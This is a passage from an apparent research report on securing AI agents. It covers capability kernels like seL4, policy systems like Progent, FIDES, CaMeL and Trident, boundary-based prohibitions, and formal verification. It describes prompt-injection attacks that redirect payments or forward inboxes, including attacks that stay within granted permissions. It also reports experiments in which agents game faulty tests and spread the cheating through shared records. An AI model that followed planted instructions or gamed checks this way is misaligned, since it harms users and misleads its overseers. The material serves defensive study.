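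Alhindi used the banking and Slack settings, which have 37 tasks and 249 attack cases, and ran every attack case three times. The agent ran in an seL4 compartment with a separate channel for each function, and the simulated world was outside the compartment. The agent had capabilities for every function in one version and only for those its current task needed in the other. The model received the full list of functions in both versions, so in the second it could still try to call a function the agent had no capability for.

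| Result | Every function permitted | Only the task's functions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% (358 of 747) | 7% (52 of 747) |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 68% | 58% |

Without seL4, 52% of the attacks succeeded, so putting the agent in a compartment made little difference until the permissions were narrower. With the narrower permissions, the fooled model tried 2,095 times to call a function it didn't have permission to use, and the kernel refused every call.

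Of the 358 attacks that had succeeded with every function permitted, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call the attack needed. Another 90 failed without such a refusal, for example because the model ignored the planted text that time, and the other 35 still succeeded. Another 17 attacks that had failed with every function permitted now succeeded, since the model doesn't behave the same way in every run.

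When there was no attack, the agent completed ten percentage points fewer tasks with the narrower permissions, a drop of about one in seven of the tasks it could otherwise do. Alhindi reports that this difference isn't statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily miss a real loss. Narrower permissions could cause such a loss because the model sometimes calls a function that the task doesn't strictly need, and it can fail the task after the call is refused.

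### What the kernel adds

A much simpler defence had already produced almost the same result. Before GPT-4o read any untrusted data, Debenedetti and colleagues had it choose the tools it would need, then removed the others. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. Their test used a different model and covered all four settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but most of the benefit in both tests probably came from least privilege, which any working enforcer could provide.

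The kernel should matter more when the attacker controls the agent's own code, for instance through a malicious plugin, because the attacker could then skip a filter in the same program. Alhindi tested this by replacing the model with a script that made every call the attacker's goal required. The script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases when every function was permitted. The kernel blocked 181 of those 248 (73%) under the narrower permissions.

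This 73% is less impressive than the fall to 7%, but it is a better measure of the kernel. The 7% depends partly on how often GPT-4o-mini is misled by planted text and how well it then carries out the attack. The script attempts every attack and makes no mistakes, and it still failed wherever the goal needed a function that the agent didn't hold. But it succeeded in 27% of the cases, so a model that carried out attacks more competently than GPT-4o-mini could do a lot more damage under the same permissions.

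Fixed attacks usually make a defence look better than it is. Willison describes an experiment in which researchers tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Rewording the planted text doesn't help against seL4, which never reads it. But an attacker can also choose a different goal, and AgentDojo's goals are fixed. An attacker who knew the agent's permissions would pick a goal within them, so the kernel might stop far fewer than 73% of such attacks.

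### Attacks within the permissions

All the attacks that succeeded under the narrower permissions used only functions that the user's own task needed. About half used the function for sending money, which the agent had in order to pay a bill. The agent could pay the attacker instead because the capability doesn't restrict who receives the money. Debenedetti and colleagues had found the same problem with their filter. In 17% of all AgentDojo cases, the tools needed for the task are also sufficient for the attack.

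A designer could replace the capability for sending money with one for paying suppliers on an approved list. The attacker would then try to get onto the list, as with the planted email in the accounts office. Further rules could check the recipient and amount against the invoice. Alhindi suggests adding such rules in a separate trusted compartment that no agent can bypass.

The permissions in the test also fit the tasks unusually closely. AgentDojo includes a reference solution for each task, and Alhindi granted exactly the functions the solution used. A real firm has to set permissions before it knows every task, so it would probably grant more and let more attacks through.

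Leaving the choice to a model can cause the opposite problem. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tried AgentDojo's tool filter with three models on some of the banking cases. The filter stopped every attack, but the models completed only 27% of ordinary tasks, down from 65%. The ten-point loss in the seL4 test may therefore be close to the smallest possible, since someone had already worked out what each task required.

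### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models are harder to fool with AgentDojo's usual method. Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models with the planted text in two places, the data a tool returns (as in Alhindi's test) and the description the model receives of what the tool does.

| Attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, text in returned data | 44% | 0% |
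| Slack, text in returned data | 64% | 0% |
| Banking, text in tool description | 11% | 18% |
| Slack, text in tool description | 0% | 29% |

If Alhindi had used GPT-5.4, the kernel might have had almost no successful attacks to prevent. But GPT-5.4 often followed the same text when it came from somewhere else. The kernel blocks a forbidden call wherever the text that led to it came from. This is a better argument for the design than the 48% starting point, which would probably be much lower with a newer model.

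### A long list of trusted parts

The office's trusted computing base is considerably larger than the seL4 kernel. Alhindi also has to trust the tools, the supervisor, the device drivers, and the program that turns the policy file into a system description. The policy file also has to match what its author intended.

The *relay*, the program that carries messages between the agents and the language model, is an especially important item on this list. It can't call a tool or contact another agent directly, but it carries all of the model's replies, and the agents do what those replies tell them to. Someone who controlled it could make the approval agent approve a payment and the payment agent send it. Requiring two agents for a payment protects the firm if one of them is hijacked, but gives much less protection if both rely on the same compromised source for their decisions. The model is also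 a source that both agents share, even though Alhindi doesn't count it as trusted.

The relay ran outside seL4, which itself ran on QEMU, a program that imitates a computer's hardware. QEMU determined which network addresses the agents could reach, so the kernel didn't control that part of the boundary. This matters because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a shared network service in July 2026. Alhindi proposes moving the relay into a virtual machine on seL4, which would bring network access under the kernel's control.

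The experiment also used a debug build of seL4, in a configuration that the kernel's proofs don't cover. The software that sets up the compartments isn't yet verified either. The results show that the design works on the cases tested, but getting the mathematical guarantee would require a different build on real hardware.

Building such a system would take more work than building an ordinary agent system, because most agent frameworks can't run directly in an seL4 compartment. Alhindi had to write the agents' loop in a small version of Python and the tools in C. The experiment didn't measure speed.

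Nobody seems to have published a replication or a detailed reply since the paper appeared in November 2026. The figures for the accounts office come from one team that Alhindi designed and one attack email, so another team could have very different failure rates. The check would be easy to try on other teams if their structure is fixed.

Many teams don't have a fixed structure. Yang and colleagues point out that working systems may start new agents, reroute messages and change who holds which authority during a job. seL4 can create and revoke capabilities while it runs, but the file that the check reads would then no longer describe the whole system. The check would have to follow every change, or use methods like the take-grant model to work out in advance which changes are possible. Restarting the system for each new permission could work for an accounts office that rarely changes its procedures,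 but not for a team that creates a new helper every few minutes.

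## Rules that need interpretation

A kernel can determine whether an agent may call the payment function but not whether a particular payment is right, which is why some attacks in the seL4 test still sent money to the attacker. To catch such payments, an enforcer has to check more than the function's name. It can check the payee and the amount, check where those details came from, or use a model to interpret the invoice. Checking the payee and amount adds the least to the trusted computing base, and using a model adds the most.

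### Limits on arguments

The easiest rule to add limits the values that an agent passes to a tool, for example by allowing payments only to accounts on the supplier list. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that works this way. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. The check is ordinary code that compares numbers and strings.

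The right limits are harder to know because they depend on the task. In Progent, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule so that posts can go only there. One of the recent emails contains a planted request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows the agent to send email.

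The planted text might also fool the model into adding such a rule. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval. Permissions can therefore never grow without someone, or some setting that stands in for a person, agreeing to it.

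On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues used a setting that approved every change that widened the policy, which they chose as the worst case. The first policy alone, which the model writes before it reads anything untrusted, reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from holding the agent to what the user had asked for. Only 6% of the changes widened the policy, so a person reviewing them would have had little to do.

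AgentDojo is an easy test in one respect, because few of its tasks let the content of a message decide what the agent does next. *Trident* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the planted text is inside the message the agent has to act on. In this test, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model, again with automatic approval. The solver can detect every widening but can't determine whether the task needs it.

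Progent adds the rules, the solver and whoever approves the changes to the trusted computing base. The rules are the weakest of these. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as tricking an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options. A false invoice for a small sum from a supplier on the list would also get through.

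### Tracking where data came from

An account number from a firm's own records deserves more trust than one from an email, even if both look normal. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that makes its decisions on this basis. Every piece of data carries one label recording whether an outsider could have influenced it and another listing who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of every source, so if Ann, Ben and Carol may read one file, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both.

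Two main rules then apply. The agent may take an important action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read all of it.

The first rule would stop an ordinary agent from doing most useful work, because reading a single email makes all of the model's later decisions untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the task. That model receives only a name for the text, such as "body of email 1", and can pass the text to a tool without reading it. If it needs a fact from the email, it can query a second model that has no tools and restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but can't use a yes or no to send the planning model an instruction.

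CaMeL, a system from Debenedetti and others, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model plans from the user's request and a second handles untrusted content, as Tallam and Miller explain in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). The system records the origin of every value and checks this record before each tool call.

Both systems stop nearly all attacks in tests. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an undefended agent in AgentDojo and none on FIDES. But they labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. A firm would have to decide which fields to distrust without having seen the attacks.

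With GPT-4o and no attack, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks, compared with 98.8% and 93.3% for the undefended agent. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES blocks by design. Other failures happened because the model mishandled the names that stood for hidden text. A stronger model, o1, made fewer of these mistakes and raised the completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

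The guarantee covers data the agent copies to an outsider, but not everything an outsider could infer from the agent's behaviour. Tallam and Miller's example is a plan that contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number. No message contains the secret, but anyone who counts the visits learns it. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would require noninterference, which is too strict for most assistants.

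The trusted base now includes the label on every data source and the code that labels each tool's results. If someone labels the supplier list as trusted but an outsider can edit it, the system will enforce the wrong rule. Both systems also treat the user's request as trustworthy, though an attacker might persuade a user to paste in a harmful one.

### A model as judge

Suppose a real supplier sends an invoice for goods that never arrived. The account is on the approved list, the amount is ordinary, and the email really is from the supplier. Catching this means comparing the invoice with delivery notes, emails and perhaps someone's memory of what they ordered. A fixed rule can do part of this if the records are tidy, but otherwise a person or a learned model has to judge.

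Learned judges have a mixed record. The reviewer in Kairos was useful, but it could release only actions that a fixed policy had deferred. Shi and colleagues tested three models that others had trained to detect planted instructions. All three did badly on AgentDojo, missing real attacks and raising many false alarms. According to Shi and colleagues, this is because such detectors work well only on text similar to their training data.

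A judge of this kind adds a language model to the trusted base, and there is no exact specification to verify it against. The attacker can also put text addressed to the judge in the invoice that the judge reads.

The judge needs more trust if it can approve payments that the other checks would refuse, because a mistake can then empty the account. If it can only block payments that have passed every other check, a mistake delays a supplier's money or leaves the firm as exposed as it would be without the judge.

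### The case for a broad enforcer

*AgentKernel* combines all these kinds of check in one mandatory layer. The paper opens with an attack in which someone plants an instruction in a comment on a proposed change to a company's code. A reviewing agent reads the comment and stores a summary of it. Later, a second agent treats the summary as trusted and deploys harmful code. AgentKernel is meant to interrupt this attack at four points.

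The first is identity. The kernel holds each agent's private key and signs on its behalf, so no agent can impersonate another or present a forged order to do a job. The second is perception, the paper's word for everything the agent reads. Incoming text is tagged with its source, then passes through a filter for known attack phrases, a language model that checks for manipulation, and a detector for attacks spread over several messages.

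Third, AgentKernel works out which sources support each remembered item and labels the items separately. If a conversation contains the user's preferences, a private email and a web page, the simplest safe method would be to label everything remembered from it as both secret and untrusted, but that would make most of the memory useless. *AgentKernel* acknowledges that an attacker could make it hard to tell which source an item came from, so that the item is labeled as more trustworthy than it should be.

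The last point is execution, where the layer gives the host operating system a list of the files and network addresses a tool may use before the tool starts. The list also applies to any program the tool starts. Afterwards, another check compares the agent's plan with a record of what happened, which can expose an agent that claims to have run a test it never ran.

According to the paper's security analysis, the trusted base consists of the registry that issues identities, the local kernel, the three interfaces to models, tools and storage, the part of the host's kernel that enforces the lists, and the cryptography. The paper later adds the language models that filter text and assess actions, and states that the base "has not been minimized".

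*AgentKernel* makes three arguments for this breadth. An attack can pass from reading to memory to action, and separate products with incompatible labels fail to track it across those steps. Agents can also skip a safeguard that runs as an optional library inside their own program. And owners who know that the limits will hold can safely give their agents more tools and let them read riskier material.

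These are good reasons to have every action pass through an enforcer and to use the same labels throughout, but weaker reasons to put the text filters in the core. By Liedtke's test, a filter belongs outside the core if an agent with a poor one harms only itself, which the fixed limits on tools are meant to ensure. Combining everything also lets mistakes spread. The paper acknowledges that a wrong identity leads to a wrong source tag, which leads to a wrong label in memory and perhaps to an overly permissive list for a tool. Later stages are supposed to recheck what they receive, but there are no measurements yet of how often that works. The paper also raises the possibility of removing the model that assesses actions if the fixed checks turn out to be good enough.

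An enforcer can monitor everything an agent does while using little judgement of its own. Arguments for a broad enforcer are mostly about how much it should see, so they don't conflict much with keeping a small core of rules to limit how much it has to interpret.

### A fixed outer limit

*Trident* describes a system, also called Trident, that uses a model's judgement without trusting it. The work is divided among three language models. A planner chooses the actions but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a reader that has no tools. A policy writer is given only the user's request, the tool descriptions and the administrator's rules. A monitor made of ordinary code checks everything the three models produce.

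In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email about a team event and to pay from the team account. The email includes a planted line saying that the caterer's bank details have changed. The system handles the request as follows:

1. Before deployment, the administrator has written a *root policy*, which neither the agent nor the user can change. It permits payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file.
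2. The policy writer turns the user's request into a narrower limit for this task, which allows one payment. It finishes before any model has read the email.
3. The planner asks which of the three vendors sent the invoice, and the reader chooses one from the list.
4. The planner looks up that vendor's record. The monitor takes the account number from the record and enables one payment to that account.

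The rule accepts only an account from the vendor's record, so it excludes the account in the planted line. The same trick of planting a line led Alhindi's coordinator to change a supplier's account.

The paper calls its main guarantee *authority confinement*. At every step *t*,

Enabled(P*t*) ⊆ E*t* ⊆ A(P*root*).

Here Enabled(P*t*) is the set of calls that the task's policy allows at that moment, E*t* is the set of calls that the policies written so far could eventually allow, and A(P*root*) is the set of calls that the root policy allows. E*t* grows only if the user confirms an amendment, which the monitor first checks against the root policy. The user can also approve a single call that goes beyond the task's limit, but it must still satisfy the root policy.

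The theorem holds even if the policy writer writes bad policies, because the monitor rejects any policy that isn't contained in the root policy. A confused model could arrange a payment to the wrong one of the three vendors, but not to anyone else. The trusted base consists of the monitor, the approval screen and the root policy, and includes no language model. The proof also assumes that every call passes through the monitor and that tools correctly report the origin of their data.

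A second theorem limits how far planted text can steer the planner. The monitor measures each answer from the reader in bits. A yes or no counts as one bit, and a choice among three vendors counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58. If the administrator allows β bits of answers and σ bits of feedback about whether actions succeeded, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. This bound is very loose in practice. The median run on the paper's own tasks used 19 to 26 bits of answers and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, and even 24 bits allow almost 17 million courses of action. The experiments set the limits on bits too high to have any effect, so all the protection came from other parts of the design.

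*Trident* compares the system with the earlier ones on AgentDojo and on a new set of 45 tasks called ReplanInject. In nearly all the new tasks, part of the plan comes from a message that contains the attack. The results below are for GPT-4.1, with every approval request granted.

| Defence | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDojo | Tasks completed under attack, ReplanInject |
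|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 56.9% | 20.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 46.4% | 9.8% |
| FIDES | 0.1% | 26.8% | 5.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 3.1% | 46.0% | 36.6% |
| Progent | 4.6% | 64.0% | 35.4% |
| Trident | 0.1% | 64.0% | 54.2% |

CaMeL and FIDES are very safe but almost useless on the new tasks, because CaMeL has to plan before it reads the message and FIDES prevents the message from influencing important actions. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs, its rules blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker. Trident does better because it lets a little information through in a fixed form. But with another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of the new tasks under attack, compared with 64.4% for Trident. Trident also costs 3.8 times as much as Progent with GPT-4.1.

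The same team designed Trident, the new tasks and the root policies, which may have improved Trident's results. But replacing the handwritten root policies with generic ones made little difference, and it still completed 52.5% of the tasks under attack.

User approval is the weak point. When the test granted every request, up to 4.8% of attacks on ReplanInject succeeded, depending on the model. None succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but real users aren't that careful. Of the 175 successful attacks, 148 came from tasks where the actions to take depend on what a message says. If a user writes "do what Jane's email says", a planted request looks just like a real one, and the paper concludes that no policy can always tell them apart.

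### Aggression and coercion

Trident's outer limit works because an administrator can write it in terms of vendors, accounts and amounts. A peacekeeping superintelligence would need an outer limit such as "no aggression" or "no coercion", neither of which is recorded as a field in any database.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested in 2022 that the idea of a boundary could help. A cell has a membrane, a person has skin and a country has a border. In his formal version, the world consists of an inside V, an environment E and a boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part P, through which the inside takes things in, and an active part A, through which it acts. For a person, P includes the eyes and ears, and A includes the hands and voice. The boundary is intact if the environment affects the inside only through P, and the inside affects the environment only through A. Critch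 measures a breach from outside as

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

where V′ and A′ are the states of the inside and the active part one moment later. This is the amount of information that the environment gives about what happens next inside, for someone who already knows the present state of the inside and its boundary. It is zero if nothing gets in except through P. A knife wound makes it positive, because the knife changes the inside without going through the senses.

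David Dalrymple, who later ran a British government research programme on AI with safety guarantees, connected this idea to a broader conjecture, the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). It holds that some set of prohibitions, all understandable to people, would very probably prevent an existential catastrophe if nobody broke them, and that it is feasible to keep them all. A possible future would score zero on each prohibition if nobody violates it, and below zero otherwise. If the hypothesis is right, an enforcer could keep the world safe without a definition of a good life or a good society. Boundaries are a natural source of such prohibitions. A ban on breaching them could be a safety property, because a breach happens at a definite moment.

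The main objection is that terms like "initiating violence" have no neutral definition. Suppose a squatter moves into an empty house and the owner drags him out. Whether the owner started the violence depends on who had a right to the house, which is what they disagree about. If Chinese police officers landed in Taiwan to arrest someone, an enforcer that forbids attacks across borders would have to decide whether they had crossed a border. If a government began to massacre an ethnic minority that wanted to secede, the enforcer would have to choose between protecting the state's border and protecting the people inside it.

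Critch's measure can show how badly something has breached a given boundary, but it doesn't settle these cases. A person, a household, a region and a state all have boundaries, and somebody has to choose which count and which gives way when they conflict. A surgeon also breaches the skin as much as an attacker does, so the measure needs an exception for consent.

Coercion is harder still. When a blackmailer writes "pay me or I'll publish the photographs", the victim only reads a message, which enters through the passive boundary, so the breach is zero. To forbid threats, the enforcer would have to distinguish them from ordinary bargaining. "Pay more or I'll stop supplying you" is normal bargaining unless the supplier has already promised to deliver at the old price, in which case the enforcer has to interpret the promise.

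Some rules avoid this problem. An enforcer could forbid the detonation of nuclear weapons or the release of an engineered virus without a theory of property or sovereignty. These prohibitions would form an outer limit like Trident's, based on physical acts the enforcer can recognise, and people could argue about the rest within that limit. Some proposals for a night-watchman include panels to interpret its remit in such disputes. But disputes over territory and secession are among the most likely causes of war, so a peacekeeper that left them all to others might not prevent many wars.

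### Harm through permitted messages

Agents can also lead one another to break rules without threats or lies, by letting others see their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem.

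Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because some problems are easier to cheat on than others, and agents on those problems would see more cheats. A later experiment controlled what the record contained. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the model used for most of the study, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in a third model. The effect is still large, but 44% of agents in the main model cheated before seeing another agent do it. One reason was a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts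 code that passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Vaid had a model review each submission before it went into the record, and the model approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat too. The rejection label marked the method as unacceptable, but agents could still learn how to pass the test from the code beside it.

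Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and no submission carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

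Whether a faulty test gets reported also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported it in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every experiment used programming problems with a deliberate fault, and most included a cheat that Vaid had planted, so the percentages may not apply in an accounts office.

The experiments still show that any enforcer that only controls access can't prevent cheating through permitted actions. Every agent had permission to read the record and submit code, so a kernel would have had nothing to refuse. By accepting the first cheat, the automated check even encouraged the others.

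Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat about a cheat with no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether it helps to delete rejected cheats from the record. Deletion would be easy to implement in a team of coding agents, but the enforcer would then be deciding which true reports about their colleagues the agents may read, which would be censorship if the agents were people or states.

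## What can be proved about an enforcer

If people can state a rule exactly, they can try to prove that software upholds it. They can state "no payment without approval" exactly, but not "no dishonest invoices". Researchers have been working on proofs about the seL4 kernel for about twenty years, so it shows how far this kind of proof can go.

### From specification to machine code

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the kernel at four levels of detail, each with its own way of choosing which thread runs next.

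| Level | What it describes | How it chooses the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each kernel call does | Pick any thread that is ready to run |
| Executable specification | How the kernel does it | Search from the highest priority down, and let equals take turns |
| C code | The program itself | Search queues that link threads together in memory |
| Binary | The instructions the processor runs | Carry out the same search in machine code |

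The proof shows that each level does only what the level above it permits. Computer scientists call this relation *refinement*. Picking the thread with the highest priority is one way of picking a thread that is ready, so the executable specification passes. C code that sometimes picked a thread still waiting for a message would fail. If B(X) stands for everything the kernel could do according to level X, then

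B(binary) ⊆ B(C) ⊆ B(executable) ⊆ B(abstract).

To prove this down to the C code, the team showed that if two neighbouring levels agree before a kernel call, they still agree after it. This required more than 150 *invariants*, facts that every kernel call preserves. For example, a capability for a thread always leads to a thread. The invariants accounted for about 80% of the work on the step from the abstract to the executable specification.

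The proof assumes nothing about the programs that run on the kernel. Even if they are faulty or hostile, no sequence of requests from them can crash the kernel or trap it in an endless loop, as long as the proof's other assumptions hold.

The program Isabelle/HOL checked every step of the proof down to the C code. For the last step, an automatic tool compares the compiled instructions with the C code one function at a time, so the proof doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

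### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel that perfectly implements a bad specification is still insecure. Klein and colleagues therefore proved that the specification itself has certain security properties. These theorems refer to a policy, a graph of what each program may do to the others. In the accounts office, the policy would let the email agent read the inbox but not access the bank.

- **Authority confinement.** If every program's rights are within the policy now, they will still be within it after any kernel call.
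- **Integrity.** A program can change only what the policy lets it change. If the email agent has no right to write to the ledger's memory, nothing it does will alter that memory.
- **Confidentiality.** A program can learn only from the parts of the system that the policy lets it learn from.

Authority confinement requires that no program have a grant right over another, because such a right caused the leak in the take-grant example. The designer can still give a trusted program this right, but then somebody has to verify that program separately.

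Confidentiality is harder to state because it compares two runs. For example, a firm may require that its email agent learn nothing from the firm's records. The requirement applies to any two states of the office that look the same to the email agent, and also to the running agent if that agent may pass information to the email agent. The records and everything else can differ. After one step from each state, the two results must still look the same to the email agent. A proof can establish this because it covers all the runs the kernel's code allows, but a monitor can't enforce it exactly.

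To prove the confidentiality theorem, the team also had to change the kernel. If the scheduler chose the next program according to what other programs were doing, a program could learn something about them from the timing of its own turns. So the team made the scheduler rotate between groups of programs in a fixed order. The theorem also holds only if the designer switches off device interrupts, so drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention.

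The abstract specification had to change too. If a specification lets the kernel output either 0 or 1, code that always outputs a secret bit is a valid refinement of it, as in Clarkson and Schneider's example. Removing such choices and repairing the older proofs took 18.5 person-months, almost half of the work on confidentiality.

### Eleven, twenty or twenty-five person-years

*Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind seL4, gives the size of the project in 2009, when the team first completed the kernel's correctness proof. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C, and covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C.

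Reports of the effort vary because they count different things.

| Person-years | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 11 | Proofs about seL4 itself |
| 20 | Those proofs, the specifications, and about 9 person-years on general tools and libraries |
| 25 | Design, documentation, implementation and verification of the whole kernel |

These figures exclude the 4.1 person-years spent on the later security proofs and the 2 spent on the binary. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to need only about 6 person-years of proof, because the tools now existed. They put the cost of seL4 at $362 per line of code, including development, compared with the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a certificate that gives less assurance.

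Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

Changing a verified kernel can also take a lot of work. One new feature, a capability that a program can use only once to reply to a message, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify. It broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

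### What the proofs take for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems hold. A failure of any of them could affect the office.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the office |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as its mathematical model describes | A memory fault changes the amount of a payment |
| About 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct | The kernel makes a mistake when it switches between agents |
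| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel correctly | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
| Devices with direct access to memory behave properly | A faulty network driver makes its device overwrite the kernel |
| The capabilities match the policy | One wrong entry gives the email agent access to the bank |
| Secrets don't escape through timing | One agent measures small delays and works out what another is doing |

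The last assumption matters only for confidentiality. The kernel's formal models contain no clock, so the theorem can't rule out timing leaks. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, researchers are still working on proofs about timing and on a way to verify versions that run on several processor cores at once.

The proofs also apply only to certain versions of the kernel. In June 2026 the company Proofcraft (2026) finished verifying the RISC-V version that controls processor time through capabilities. In August it proved confidentiality on 64-bit ARM. Alhindi's office ran on a build that no proof covers.

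The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite continuous testing and more than a decade of use. It has found defects in unverified versions, such as the multicore version, and small defects in every kind of unverified code within the verified versions, including the boot code. The proofs have evidently worked where they apply, so anyone attacking an enforcer built on seL4 would do best to start with the assumptions behind the proofs.

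### Bugs in verified systems

Other verified systems show the same pattern. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent, and each came with a machine-checked proof.

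Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could make the tools accept an incorrect program.
- Two were in specifications.

Researchers looked specifically for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none. Unverified systems of this kind often have such bugs, so the proofs clearly helped.

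Most of the errors were ordinary. Verdi's server crashed if the network delivered only part of a request. A client could also hide an extra command inside a request. Chapar depended on a reliable network, so if the network delivered an old update twice, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data.

A payment gate could fail in the same way. Suppose someone proves that it sends each approved payment to the bank exactly once. If the network then duplicates the message and the bank acts on both copies, the firm pays twice even though the theorem is true.

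These three systems were prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to estimate how often verified software fails. But the bugs were concentrated in the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code, few enough for a firm to test heavily. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for these parts that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Proofs written by AI

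Much of the cost of verification came from paying experts to write proofs by hand. AI can now do a lot of this work, and a proof checker will reject any invalid proofs it writes.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on explanations of existing seL4 proofs. The model proved 51.7% of 660 seL4 theorems that were not in its training data. The best earlier result was 27.1%, on a different selection of theorems.

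*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that proved 77.6% of another set of seL4 theorems. A model suggests one step at a time, and Isabelle tries it. Other tools repair failed steps and discard any line of argument that has a counterexample. The program then continues from the most promising point, and runs a conventional automatic prover if the search fails.

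The two results used different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress during the year. In both tests, people had already written the statement of each theorem. A big part of the original work had been deciding what to prove and breaking a large proof into thousands of smaller theorems.

General coding agents may make such specialised systems unnecessary. In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 849 proof tasks from verified systems written in the programming language Rust. The best combination of model and agent completed over 80% of them, averaging about seven minutes each. The strongest models did better in an ordinary coding agent with access to the checker than in a system full of detailed guidance. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) likewise found that general agents could replace specialised proof systems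 and get better results.

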